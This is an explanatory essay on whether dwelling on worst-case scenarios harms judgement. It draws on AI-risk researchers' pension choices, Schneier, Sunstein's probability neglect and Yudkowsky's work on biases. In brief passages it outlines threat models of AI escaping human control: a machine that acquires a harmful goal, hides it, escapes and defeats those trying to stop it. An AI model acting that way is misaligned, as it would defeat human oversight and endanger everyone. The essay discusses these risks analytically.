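# Does imagining worst-case scenarios help or harm judgement? Everyday reasoning and catastrophic risk from AI

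## What worst-case thinking is and what is disputed

Worst-case thinking means imagining the worst outcome that could happen and giving it a major role in what one believes or does. Most people do it sometimes. People who study catastrophic risks, especially the risk that advanced artificial intelligence will escape human control, spend much of their working week on it. They often use extreme-scenario analysis, which means deliberately and systematically working through very bad outcomes to assess or prevent them. Critics and defenders disagree about how worst-case thinking affects a person's judgement, both of the danger itself and of unrelated everyday matters.

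*No-one in my org puts money in their pension* (Tobes, 2024) describes meeting a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want) at a London party in the summer of 2022. The researcher said that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need it. For weeks afterwards, Tobes wondered whether to pay in less too. By February 2023 Tobes was waking most mornings with a vague sense of doom, and looked out over the rooftops of East London and pictured swarms of drones coming to kill people. In March a friend asked for a probability of catastrophe, and after much wavering Tobes said "maybe like 20%". Tobes thought about the pension again in June, at an event where several guests had put the chance of everyone being dead within about seven years at 75%.

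Suppose the researcher at the party also has a flight to book, and a child who wants to walk to school alone. His job requires him to think about how everyone might die. Does this thinking change what he decides about the pension, the flight and the walk, and if so, does it make those decisions worse?

Some people who study catastrophic risks have skipped saving for retirement since at least the 1950s. Late in that decade Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst of nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, did not pay into its "extremely generous" retirement plan, according to Bunk's *Daniel Ellsberg Is Still Thinking About the Papers*. Ellsberg lived to describe the choice in a book decades later, but his survival is only weak evidence that he misjudged the danger, since a war with a 30% chance of happening would still be avoided 70% of the time. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence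 Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on AI safety, has paid nothing into his workplace retirement account for about ten years. He thinks there is a more than 50% chance that humanity has less than a decade left, according to Gioino (2026), *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

Yet someone can make a gloomy estimate and still plan for a normal future. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks advanced AI would very likely wipe out everything of value if it were built reasonably soon, but he still tells readers to save for retirement. A normal future could happen, and savings would also be useful in many of the strange futures. An American who empties a retirement account early pays only a 10% penalty, plus tax.

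### Imagining, estimating and deciding

Soares and Mowshowitz share a fear but act differently because imagining, estimating and deciding are separate acts. Imagining an outcome means working out what it would be like and how it could come about. Estimating means giving it a probability. Deciding means choosing what to do, given the probability, the size of the loss and the drawbacks of the precautions. Somebody can describe in detail how an AI could release a virus without estimating how likely that is, or put the probability at 20% without recommending anything.

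People who work on AI risk have noticed that they confuse two questions about worst-case thinking. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a forum post written for such researchers, credits Mary Phuong with separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to focus effort on the cases in which they do. People can focus on bad outcomes without expecting them, just as a fire brigade trains on days when it expects no fires.

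The confusion can also make people too relaxed. A participant in the discussion of *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* distinguishes conservative predictions from conservative decisions, using masks early in the COVID pandemic as an example. Many experts thought the evidence for masks was lacking and did not suggest that people wear them anyway, so they were cautious in their claims but not in their advice. The same participant doubts that this explains much of the disagreement over AI, because they think many machine-learning researchers do not consider human extinction as a possible outcome at all. If so, those researchers have left extinction out when imagining outcomes and have never estimated its probability.

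A small invented example shows how an error can enter at each step. A traveller with comfortable savings is about to fly abroad. The chance of a medical emergency there that costs £50,000 is 1 in 10,000. The *expected loss*, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, is therefore £5. An insurer will cover the bill for £20. Going by expected loss alone, the traveller should turn the policy down and get on the plane. (Somebody whom such a bill would ruin could sensibly pay a good deal more than £5, which is why this traveller has savings.)

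| What the traveller does | Probability | Loss | Figure acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no error | 1 in 10,000 | £50,000 | £5 |
| Imagines a bill ten times too large | 1 in 10,000 | £500,000 | £50 |
| Comes to feel that the risk is 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | £50,000 | £50 |
| Knows the odds, then acts as if the bill were certain | 1 in 10,000, replaced by 1 | £50,000 | £50,000 |

A traveller who overestimates the bill and one who overestimates its probability would both buy the policy, so an onlooker could not tell which mistake each had made. Acting as if the bill were certain has far larger consequences. If no insurer offered cover, a traveller who did this would cancel a £2,000 holiday to avoid a risk worth £5. Better statistics would help someone who feels the risk is 1 in 1,000, but not someone who already knows the odds and ignores them. So an experiment that records only what people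 do, such as buying insurance or cancelling a trip, cannot by itself show that imagining a disaster made it seem more likely.

Multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the number of lives at stake can give an enormous figure even when the probability is small. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes a case for mathematicians working on AI safety: if they reduced the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of everyone alive. A person can therefore take a danger very seriously while thinking it improbable. However, the result is only as accurate as the probability used, and a tenfold error in that probability becomes an error of tens of millions of lives.

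The same steps apply to a pension. *How much money should we be saving for retirement* proposes a rule of thumb for savers, which is to estimate the probability that transformative AI (AI that remakes society) will not have arrived by the time they retire, and save that percentage of what they would otherwise have saved. Someone who puts that probability at 60% would save 60% as much, and would save nothing only if certain that transformative AI would arrive before then. A reader called Ustice made a similar point in a reply to Annapurna (2026), in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*: a person with an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, in which they have a whole life ahead. Soares might answer that he expects to retire much more than ten years from now, so his probability of never reaching that age is higher than the figure for the next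 decade.

Tobes's readers disagreed over different steps in the reasoning. In the replies to *No one in my org puts money in their pension* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader addressed the cost of deciding wrongly, explaining that American retirement accounts are easier to withdraw from than they sound and protect savings from bankruptcy. Another reader revised the estimate after new AI models came out ahead of schedule, and came to regret every contribution.

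### A danger with no past cases

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The main fear about AI is that systems more capable than people would pursue goals their makers never intended, and that people would be unable to stop them. Others fear what a government or a small group could do with such systems while still in control of them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that people who quote a probability of "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or something broader, and that there is no objective probability to check their estimates against. For most dangers, one would begin with the *base rate*, which is how often such events have happened in the past. Airlines, for example, have flown enough planes for people to calculate how often they crash. But nobody has yet built a machine that outperforms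 people at everything, and humanity has never died out. The lack of past extinctions is less reassuring than a record of no lift accidents would be, because nobody would be left to record an extinction.

One can still count a wider class of events, but the answer then depends on the class chosen. This is why Tobes hesitated in March 2023. New technologies have usually done good and none has ever killed humanity, which suggests a very low probability. But more powerful newcomers have often brought sudden ruin to small groups of people, including many indigenous peoples, which suggests a much higher one. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) treats the lack of data as a reason to distrust the percentages altogether.

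Many people who work on AI risk do not think the probability of catastrophe is low. One Anthropic researcher puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The median answer of AI researchers in a 2023 survey, cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Soares thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome, so the objection that he dwells on remote possibilities misses what he believes. A critic can reply that he reached his estimate by dwelling on catastrophe, and he can answer that he dwells on it because his estimate is high. The estimate alone cannot settle this dispute, which requires independent evidence about how imagining an outcome affects estimates of its probability.

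Psychologists have two ideas about how imagining a worst case might affect judgement. The *availability heuristic* is the habit of judging an event likely because examples or images of it come easily to mind. It often works, since common things are easy to remember. It should mislead when they come to mind easily for another reason, such as watching a film or spending a month writing scenarios, because the event is then vivid even though it hasn't happened. *Affect* is the good or bad feeling that a thought or event arouses, and people may take a strong feeling of dread as a sign that the danger is great. Easy recall and dread can each occur without the other. An accident investigator may recall a hundred crashes without feeling afraid, and a nervous passenger may feel terror without thinking of any particular crash.

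Tobes's mornings at the window had both ingredients, and also show how hard it is for people to trace the cause of their own gloom. The post lists the winter darkness, a general tendency to anxiety and the lack of secure funding as other possible sources. It would be wrong to attribute all of the gloom to availability just because the drones were vivid. A familiar name also doesn't establish that an effect exists. *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, which set out to list biases that would impair people's assessment of the danger, warns that many experiments on such biases had failed when other researchers repeated them.

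### Four possible effects

The *risk domain* is the particular danger a person is analysing, here catastrophe from AI. *Spillover* is a change in judgement outside that domain caused by thinking about the danger inside it. Thinking about worst cases could have any of these effects:

- The imagined risk seems likelier. The researcher's estimate for AI catastrophe goes up because he has pictured it so often. This happens inside the risk domain.
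- Other risks seem likelier. He also comes to overrate the chance of a plane crash. This is spillover.
- Other risks are crowded out. AI takes up so much of his attention that he gives too little thought to the busy road on the way to school. This is spillover too, in the opposite direction.
- He carries a habit of deciding by the worst case into daily life. He knows perfectly well how rarely children come to harm on the walk, and forbids it because the harm would be unbearable. This is spillover in the way he decides, and his estimates may all be sound.

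The everyday decision to save for a pension also depends on a forecast about AI, because people need a pension only if there will be a future to retire in. If the researcher stops saving because he overrates the danger, he has made one mistake about AI risk and acted on it. His judgement of everything else may be as good as his neighbour's. The flight and the walk to school are better tests of spillover, because whether the plane lands safely next month has nothing to do with AI. The stories about pensions that circulate in this field don't settle whether spillover occurs.

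If worry about one risk crowds out worry about another, a person can seem calm about the second. Gowers writes that until recently his "anxiety of choice" was climate change, and that he had thought much less about extinction from AI. The phrase suggests that people can only worry about so much at once, though one remark cannot show that either fear displaced the other. Crowding out lowers concern about other risks, while a general rise in fear increases it, so a study that averaged over many people could find no change even if both were happening.

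Worst-case thinking does not always do harm in daily life, either. In late January 2020 a government economist assured Tobes that the response to a new virus in China was an overreaction. A few weeks later a housemate who spent a lot of time on internet rationality forums followed advice he found there and began carrying crates of canned soup up to his room, while the others rolled their eyes. He had taken the pandemic seriously before they did, and the soup was all he had spent money on. In the essay *You will be OK*, a professor who also works for an AI company would leave most preparation for the worst to governments and companies, and hopes that readers will spend their own time and mental energy on "thinking positive and preparing for the weird".

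Critics such as the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010), argue that imagining the worst replaces risk analysis with fear and leads to bad decisions, about flights and children as well as terrorism. Defenders argue that the only way to assess an unprecedented disaster is to work out in detail how it might happen. Others use worst cases to find the weak points in a plan and decide where to focus their effort, but don't treat them as forecasts.

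## The case that worst-case thinking spoils judgement

At a security conference, a moderator asked a panel of experts for their nightmare scenarios, and they named attacks on the power grid, the financial system and communications networks. Schneier, who answered that afternoon, said his nightmare was that people would keep talking about their nightmare scenarios. In *Worst-Case Thinking* he defines the habit more narrowly than most people would, as imagining the worst outcome "and then acting as if it were a certainty". He gives four arguments against it, most of which depend on people treating the worst outcome as certain.

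### Schneier's four arguments

Schneier's first complaint is that worst-case thinkers list what could go wrong if they act but leave out what they lose by not acting. One of his examples is the eruption of the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull in April 2010, when authorities closed most of Europe's airspace because of the ash. They had some reason to worry, because in 1982 ash over Indonesia had stopped all four engines of a British Airways jumbo jet before the crew restarted them. But the closure stranded more than 8.5 million passengers, according to *Volcanic Ash in the Atmosphere and Risks for Civil Aviation* (Alexander, 2013), and Schneier adds that patients could die waiting for transplant organs.

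The ash cloud supports Schneier's argument less well than he suggests. The authorities could not have fully weighed the harm of closing the airspace against the danger of flying, because there was no agreed limit on how much ash an engine could take. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Did Eyjafjallajokull kill the precautionary principle* (2010), the International Civil Aviation Organisation set a safe level only on 20 April, several days into the closure, and this appears to be what let planes fly again. Until then, the authorities would have known the harm fairly well and the danger hardly at all. Bear Giles, a reader of Schneier's blog, also thought Schneier had the wrong worst case, because the ash might damage thousands of aircraft at once and so delay organ deliveries for months.

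Airport security is a better example of Schneier's point. Evans (2012), in *Nightmare Scenario*, argues that long queues at new security checks led more Americans to drive, which is much more dangerous than flying, and that thousands more people died on the roads as a result. If he is right, the people who designed the checks considered the hijackings they might prevent but overlooked the road deaths they might cause.

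Schneier also objects that worst-case thinkers shift the burden of proof. Anyone who wants to act must show that the worst case is impossible, which nobody can do. During the ash crisis, airlines' test flights found "no irregularities at all", according to an industry official quoted in Furedi's *This shutdown is about more than volcanic ash* (2010). But while any level of ash was considered unsafe, no number of successful test flights could have met the standard.

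Yet Schneier himself thinks the burden of proof should fall on whoever proposes a change to the status quo. In the ash crisis, that would be the people closing the airspace. With a new technology, it would be the people building it, so someone who wanted to slow down advanced AI could quote Schneier in support. His objection is best understood as being about how much proof to demand, because people who must prove that disaster is impossible can never do anything.

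He also argues that people can find a worst case for either side of almost any question. A nuclear power station could melt down, but without it the country could run short of electricity and collapse into anarchy. In the United States, a presidential commission concluded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island that the radiation would cause either no cancers or too few to detect. Evans says that public fear nevertheless stopped the building of new nuclear plants for 30 years, and that the coal and oil plants built instead surely did far more harm. He overstates the role of fear, since utilities were already cancelling orders before the accident and went on to finish many of the plants they had started. But he is right to compare nuclear power with the plants built in its place. The strongest reason to prefer nuclear power was the steady toll of air pollution from coal and oil, which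 neither worst case includes.

Carlo Graziani, another reader, replied that this repeated the complaint about half-counted costs. It nearly does, but a person could look at the worst case on both sides and then apply *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities. Someone who thought anarchy worse than a meltdown would build the power station and could not use the same rule to argue against it. So Schneier's argument works against people who pick whichever worst case suits them, but not against people who apply one rule consistently.

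Finally, Schneier says that worst-case thinking "validates ignorance", because people fill the gaps in their knowledge with whatever they can imagine. He quotes Donald Rumsfeld's remark that "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Rumsfeld, then the American defence secretary, said this in February 2002 after a reporter asked whether he had evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. The United States invaded Iraq the next year and found no stockpiles.

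Finding no evidence of a danger is more reassuring when the search was more likely to detect it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a country has hidden weapons, and that inspectors would have an 80% chance of finding them if they existed. The chance that the weapons exist and the inspectors miss them is then 10%, and the chance that there are no weapons is 50%. If the inspectors find nothing, the probability of hidden weapons falls to 10 out of 60, or about 17%. If they had only a 10% chance of finding existing weapons, it falls only to about 47%. Schneier is therefore right about people who learn nothing from a thorough search, but his argument is weaker for dangers that nobody knows how to search for. A reader who signed as kangaroo objected that unique events have no known probability distribution, and that making one up can be worse than admitting ignorance, as it was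 for the banks that relied on elegant formulas to price mortgage derivatives.

### A 1% chance treated as certain

The standard example of acting as if the worst were certain is a remark attributed to Dick Cheney, the American vice president. In PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind reads aloud his account of a briefing in November 2001. The head of the CIA told Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists in Kandahar a few weeks before the September 11 attacks. Cheney, in Suskind's account, replied that if there was a 1% chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a bomb, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". He also called the threat a "low-probability, high-impact event", according to Time's *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*. So Cheney did not think the bomb was likely, just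 as the traveller who acts as if a medical bill were certain knows that it is improbable.

Suppose the bomb would kill 100,000 people. At a probability of 1%, the expected loss is 1,000 lives, which justifies a very large effort to prevent it. Treating the bomb as certain raises the expected loss to 100,000, and could justify a response that killed tens of thousands. The doctrine would also make it impossible to set priorities, because a 1% threat and a 60% threat of the same size would call for the same response. In a case like Iraq, it would contradict itself. Schneier points out that Saddam Hussein might have used nuclear weapons if America had not invaded, and that an invasion might have spread violence across the Middle East. A government that gave each outcome a 1% chance would have to treat both as certain, and so would have to both invade and not invade.

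None of this counts against imagining the bomb. A reader called matt a made this point to Schneier using the example of a house fire. Homeowners can imagine their house burning down and respond by buying insurance and making sure the family knows how to get out, without banning matches and candles within 50 feet of it. On this view, the response to a scenario deserves scepticism, rather than the scenario itself.

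Schneier seems to agree in practice. He has run an annual contest, partly as a joke, for the most unlikely but still plausible terrorist plot. In 2023 he signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority. He explains in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he doesn't think AI threatens human extinction and considers it "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over".

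The reply answers most of his case against people who study catastrophes. Someone who imagines an AI takeover, estimates its likelihood and weighs the cost of preventing it has considered both sides, has not demanded proof of safety and has not picked a worst case to suit their argument. Even the complaint about ignorance applies only if they ignore the evidence. To rebut the reply, a critic needs to show that imagining the worst tends to make people decide badly, whatever they intend.

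### Probability neglect

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described one way this could happen in *Probability Neglect*, an article of 2002. Sunstein argued that when an outcome arouses strong feelings, people react to how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. (He later defended maximin for some catastrophes.)

We can tell whether a traveller overestimates the risk of a medical bill or neglects probability by changing the odds and seeing whether the amount they would pay for insurance changes. If the risk went up tenfold, a traveller who merely overestimates it would still pay roughly ten times as much, while one who neglects probability would pay about the same whatever the odds.

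Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, did this in the experiments that Sunstein relied on most. They told people the exact odds of a painful electric shock, or of losing $20, and asked what they would pay to avoid it. The median answers were:

| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

As the probability rose from 1% to 99%, the price people would pay to avoid losing $20 rose eighteenfold, while the price they would pay to avoid the shock less than doubled. Dividing each price by its probability shows that people valued avoiding the shock at about $10 when its probability was 99%, but at $700 when it was 1%. They also overpaid to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, as if the loss were $100, but that is a much smaller mistake.

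Rottenstreich and Hsee found a similar pattern with pleasant outcomes. When students chose between $50 for certain and a certain kiss from their favourite film star, 70% preferred the money. When they chose between a 1% chance of each, 65% preferred the kiss.

Sunstein also ran a small study in which he asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. Some read that the risk was 1 in a million and others that it was 1 in 100,000. Students offered more to remove the higher risk, but far less than ten times as much, and they also offered more when the cancer was described in gruesome detail. Strong feeling can't fully explain why the offers rose so little with the risk, since they also rose by much less than tenfold among students who read a plain description. People may find it hard to tell one tiny probability from another.

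Some of this evidence has not held up well. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated the kiss experiment in many laboratories and found a tiny effect in the opposite direction. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, gives the effect size as −0.08; psychologists usually call 0.2 small. It lists no other attempt to repeat the study. That leaves the electric shock experiment, which is closer to what people fear about disasters. An older experiment gives it some support, since people waiting for a shock had much the same heart rate whether the chance of it was 50% or 100%. But heart rate doesn't show how people make decisions, and one table of prices is little evidence for a theory about how people respond to terrorism or AI.

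If probability neglect is real, the reply about house fires doesn't answer it, because the neglect would link imagining a disaster to responding badly to it. An AI researcher who pictured the end of the world every day might know the odds but stop acting on them. Nobody in these experiments had that kind of job. Daily practice with probabilities might protect a person from neglecting them, or daily dread might make the neglect worse.

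### Teaching people to feel defenceless

Frank Furedi, a sociologist at the University of Kent whom Schneier quotes, blames worst-case thinking on a whole culture. In *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, he says that Western governments and campaigners have moved from "probabilistic" thinking, in which people ask how likely a danger is, to "possibilistic" thinking, in which they ask only what could go wrong and can always answer "everything". He argues that people can calculate and reduce a known risk but can do nothing about a threat that officials describe as unknowable, and that they feel more defenceless the more they hear of such threats.

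Furedi's longest example is the millennium bug. In the late 1990s experts warned that many computers would read the year 2000 as 1900. A Wall Street economist thought this could cause a famine in the United States, and Lloyd's of London said it would not insure ships that weren't certified as ready. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the problem, and very little went wrong. Furedi concludes that worst-case thinking had made a technical fault look like an apocalypse. But successful repairs would have had the same result, and he doesn't try to find out how much of the money was wasted.

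He also has little evidence that possibilistic thinking makes people feel vulnerable. He mentions surveys in which elderly women worry about crime far more than young men, although young men are victims more often. This shows that fear doesn't always match risk, but not that warnings about unknown threats caused the fear. An elderly woman may be a victim less often because she stays at home, and a mugging could injure her more seriously. A better test would measure how defenceless people felt before and after they heard such warnings.

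If Furedi is right, imagining disasters does harm by causing fear, even when nobody does anything foolish as a result. Evans takes this idea furthest. He approves of the American government's decision to stop requiring environmental impact statements to discuss worst cases, because he thinks that when a worst case is extremely unlikely, the fear caused by considering it far outweighs the benefits. This is an objection to imagining the worst at all, and it is hard to apply, since somebody has to consider a worst case before anyone can know that it is extremely unlikely.

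### Parents and the bus stop

Lenore Skenazy, an American campaigner for children's independence, makes the clearest claim about everyday life. In Free-Range Kids' *Why “Worst-Case Thinking” Gets It Wrong* (2010), published the day after Schneier's essay, she applied his argument to parents. She wrote that parents go from thinking a daughter who plays outside *may* be kidnapped to thinking she probably *will* be. She says they then keep her indoors and never ask what she would have gained by walking to school and becoming street-smart.

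Skenazy later called this "worst first thinking". In Free-Range Kids' *How to Worry Less About Very Unlikely Dangers* (2024), she describes a parent who drives a child to the bus stop every day and can truthfully say the child has never been kidnapped. Skenazy answers that there is a 99.999% chance the child would have been safe on foot. The figure seems improvised, but her point doesn't depend on it. A parent who always drives never sees the child walk there safely, so nothing corrects the fear. She advises parents to write down exactly what they are afraid of and then let the child go.

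Crime figures might reassure parents who believe kidnapping is likely. Other parents, like the AI researcher, know that what they fear is rare. If they still forbid the walk to school, they may need a few walks without incident rather than figures.

Evans reports that far fewer children cycle to school than a few decades ago and that children play closer to home, but he says he knows of no study that has measured the psychological change behind this. Heavier traffic could explain part of these trends. His best numbers are about fever. In 1980 the physician Barton Schmitt found that 63% of caregivers worried a great deal that a fever could do serious harm, and that 18% thought a mild one of 102°F could cause brain damage. Two decades later, doctors at Johns Hopkins found that attitudes had hardly changed and that parents were giving children dangerously high doses of fever medicine. So parents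 exaggerate some dangers, and can hurt their children by guarding against them. However, a parent with no general habit of expecting the worst may still be wrong about fever because of bad information.

### Scenarios about AI and war

In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a paper for the Brookings Institution think tank, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) apply this criticism to AI. They discuss what they call "futurethink", in which policymakers use fictional scenarios to predict how AI and other new technologies will affect security. The scenarios come from simulations, war games, worst-case planning and science fiction. Montgomery and Nelson think that planners often use them because nobody can calculate the probabilities. But planners still judge how likely a scenario is when a report gives no probabilities, and they may think it likely because it is detailed or frightening, or because they read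 it first. If so, imagining the worst can distort their judgement before they make any decision.

They also worry that a few exotic scenarios will crowd out many ordinary ones. Citing Nancy Kanwisher, they report that 90% of the nuclear war scenarios at the RAND Corporation in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, which was a very unlikely way for a war to start. Planning for that attack encouraged America to keep its weapons ready to fire at a moment's notice, which made an accidental launch more likely. Spending most of their time on a surprise attack was enough for planners to have this effect, even if none of them believed one was certain.

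Montgomery and Nelson's AI example is weaker. They find it extraordinarily implausible that an AI told to make paperclips would end up exterminating humanity in a war over resources, and say the story distracts people from likelier dangers, such as an AI "that deliberately seizes power or harms others". Many AI safety researchers would be surprised to see this offered as the sober alternative, since it is what they fear most. Montgomery and Nelson also want scenarios to stay close to existing technology and avoid relying on machine-learning methods that don't exist yet. A planner who had followed this advice in 2020 would have ruled out much of what AI systems can do now.

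Montgomery and Nelson blame the 1% doctrine for America's fixation on Iraqi weapons, and they show that fiction has influenced presidents. Ronald Reagan became more worried about nuclear war after seeing the television film *The Day After*, and Bill Clinton spent more on defence against biological weapons after reading *The Cobra Event*, a thriller whose plot was biologically implausible. These stories didn't necessarily lead to worse decisions, however. Reagan went on to sign a treaty that abolished a class of nuclear missiles. Montgomery and Nelson still recommend using scenarios, but they want a wide range of them, including dull ones, written by experts.

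### Does the habit spread?

Several critics suggest that people who focus on the worst case for one danger start to do the same for others. Joe, a reader of Schneier's blog, compared worst-case thinking to "a virus that seems to spread from topic to topic". Furedi sees the same attitude in campaigns about terrorism, public health, child safety and global warming, and Skenazy describes a culture obsessed with the downside of almost everything. If they are right, separating imagination from action does not prevent this spread, and a researcher who reasons impeccably about AI could still become unable to let his child walk to school.

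But these critics describe worst-case thinking about many topics without showing that it spread from one to another. Fear of blame could produce the pattern by itself. A reader called dreamfish pointed out that risk analysts who expect to lose their jobs over one missed danger will label everything high risk. Lamont Granquist described colleagues who guarded against every theoretical flaw because nobody would fire them for the wasted time. Officials in charge of airports, schools and hospitals could all become too cautious for this reason without picking up the habit from each other.

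To show that the habit of worst-case thinking spreads, a study would have to track how the same people judge different dangers. It could test, for example, whether researchers who spend a month writing scenarios about AI become more reluctant to fly. Psychologists have run experiments on spillover, but the critics don't rely on them.

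## The case that catastrophic risk from AI cannot be judged without extreme scenarios

People who defend extreme-scenario analysis argue that the past is a poor guide to human extinction. They also argue that even a small chance of extinction could justify a large effort to prevent it, because so much is at stake. A person could accept either argument and reject the other.

### What the past leaves out

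Furedi uses "possibilistic" as a criticism, but Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University, had already used it with approval. Clarke (2005) objects in *Worst Cases* that people now equate reason with thinking in probabilities, and he wants them to pay more attention to consequences. In University of Chicago Press' *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he says airline passengers know that crashes are very rare and also know what happens when a plane gets into serious trouble at thirty thousand feet. He thinks it is reasonable to worry about both the likelihood and the consequences. His later article *Possibilistic thinking* recommends the approach as a complement to probability that still takes likelihood into account, so he doesn't fit Furedi's picture of people who ask only what could go wrong.

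Some of Clarke's examples need no special kind of thinking. He says that life insurance buyers are betting that they will die today, which is improbable, and that nobody calls them irrational. But insurers price those policies from death rates at each age, and buyers can weigh the price against the expected loss to their families. He is more persuasive about disasters with too few past cases to count, such as the September 11 attacks. Thinking such a disaster through can also show planners what they would need. Clarke pointed out that undertakers would become critical in a big flu epidemic, because bodies would pile up without them. In the spring of 2020, hospitals in New York stored the dead in refrigerated lorries.

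Experience can also make people too calm. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) takes its main example from research on flood plains, where residents treated the floods they had recently seen as the worst they needed to worry about. When dams and levees stopped the small floods, people felt safe and took fewer precautions. Big floods then did so much more damage that the average yearly loss went up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Soares now runs, suggests that people may underestimate the risk of extinction for the same reason, since nobody has ever seen one. If he is right, the availability heuristic can also lead people to underrate a danger they have never pictured.

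A record of survival can be evidence that the risk of extinction is low, though defenders of extreme scenarios often say it proves little because nobody would be left to record an extinction. Suppose there were a thousand planets, half with a 1% risk of extinction each century and half with a 50% risk. After ten centuries, about 450 of the safer planets would still have inhabitants, and at most one or two of the others would. Anyone still alive would be right to guess that they lived on a safer planet. Philosophers dispute whether people who know of only one inhabited planet can reason like this. The dispute hardly matters for AI, because humanity had no machines more capable than itself in past centuries, so its survival then is very little evidence of how safe it would be to live with them.

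An analyst who adds up a list of risks in effect gives a probability of zero to any danger that nobody has imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the central problem in estimating harm from AI. Yudkowsky describes a similar failure in finance. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose founders included two winners of the Nobel Prize in economics, relied on a model based on past markets. In 1998 Russia defaulted on its bonds, markets moved in ways the model had treated as practically impossible, and the fund lost more than $500 million in one day.

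Imagining a disaster can also correct an estimate of how bad it would be. The economist William Nordhaus built a well-known climate model that uses a simple formula to convert warming into lost output. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman extends the formula to 10°C of warming and gets a loss of 19% of world output. If this happened in 200 years, it would be equivalent to the economy growing by 1.9% a year until then instead of 2%. Weitzman then considers what such a world would be like. He cites a study of 11 or 12°C of warming, which found that more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, about six hours of exposure to the heat would kill them. Nobody could have learned this from the formula, which Nordhaus never meant for such high temperatures.

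Yet scenarios need details, and every added detail makes a scenario less likely. Yudkowsky gives an example from a forecasting congress during the Cold War. One group of analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that break and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave a higher figure, although two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. Yudkowsky admits that he has made up overly detailed scenarios himself. He also once put a 90% chance on AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, a claim he later called "complete gibberish" because he had no basis for such a precise forecast.

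He also describes the opposite mistake. A story with seven steps, each 90% likely, has only about a 48% chance of coming true, and people tend to guess higher. With seven separate dangers, each 10% likely, the chance of at least one happening is about 52%, and people tend to guess lower. (Both figures assume that the events are independent.) A sceptic about catastrophic risk from AI may see a story in which a machine has to acquire a harmful goal, hide it, escape and defeat everyone who tries to stop it, while someone who defends the case for that risk may see many ways for things to go wrong, any one of which would be enough. Analysts who have worked out only one scenario are poorly placed to judge who is right.

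### Multiplying by eight billion

Gowers's sum implies that a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction is an expected loss of eight million lives, but few people would worry about it eight million times as much as about one death. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, researchers asked people how large a tax rise they would accept to stop birds drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Sunstein worried that strong feelings make people ignore how likely a disaster is, whereas Yudkowsky worries that feelings don't keep growing with the number of victims, so people need to do the multiplication on paper.

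Weitzman suggests a rough way to turn such risks into money. American studies of how much people will pay to avoid small risks of death put the value of a life at about $10 million. Applying that figure to extinction gives these results:

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | What an average American would pay to avoid their own share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $10 |
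| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | $10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | $100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | $1 million |

The last figure is unrealistic because it is about twenty years' income, which most people could never pay. The method is meant for small risks, and Weitzman says his own use of it has many serious flaws. The method also puts no value on the survival of humanity beyond what people would pay to save themselves.

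An error in the probability matters more here than in most decisions. An insurer that misjudges the chance of a medical emergency abroad will find out from the year's claims and can change its prices. Nobody can correct an estimate of extinction risk like this. The error can also reverse the decision. Suppose that slowing down AI would remove the risk entirely but delay new medicines, and that ten million people would die as a result. With eight billion people alive, slowing down would save eight million lives in expectation if the risk is 1 in 1,000, which is fewer than the delay would lose, but 16 million if the risk is 1 in 500. The break-even point is 1 in 800, and nobody can estimate the risk from AI precisely enough to say whether it is higher or lower than that.

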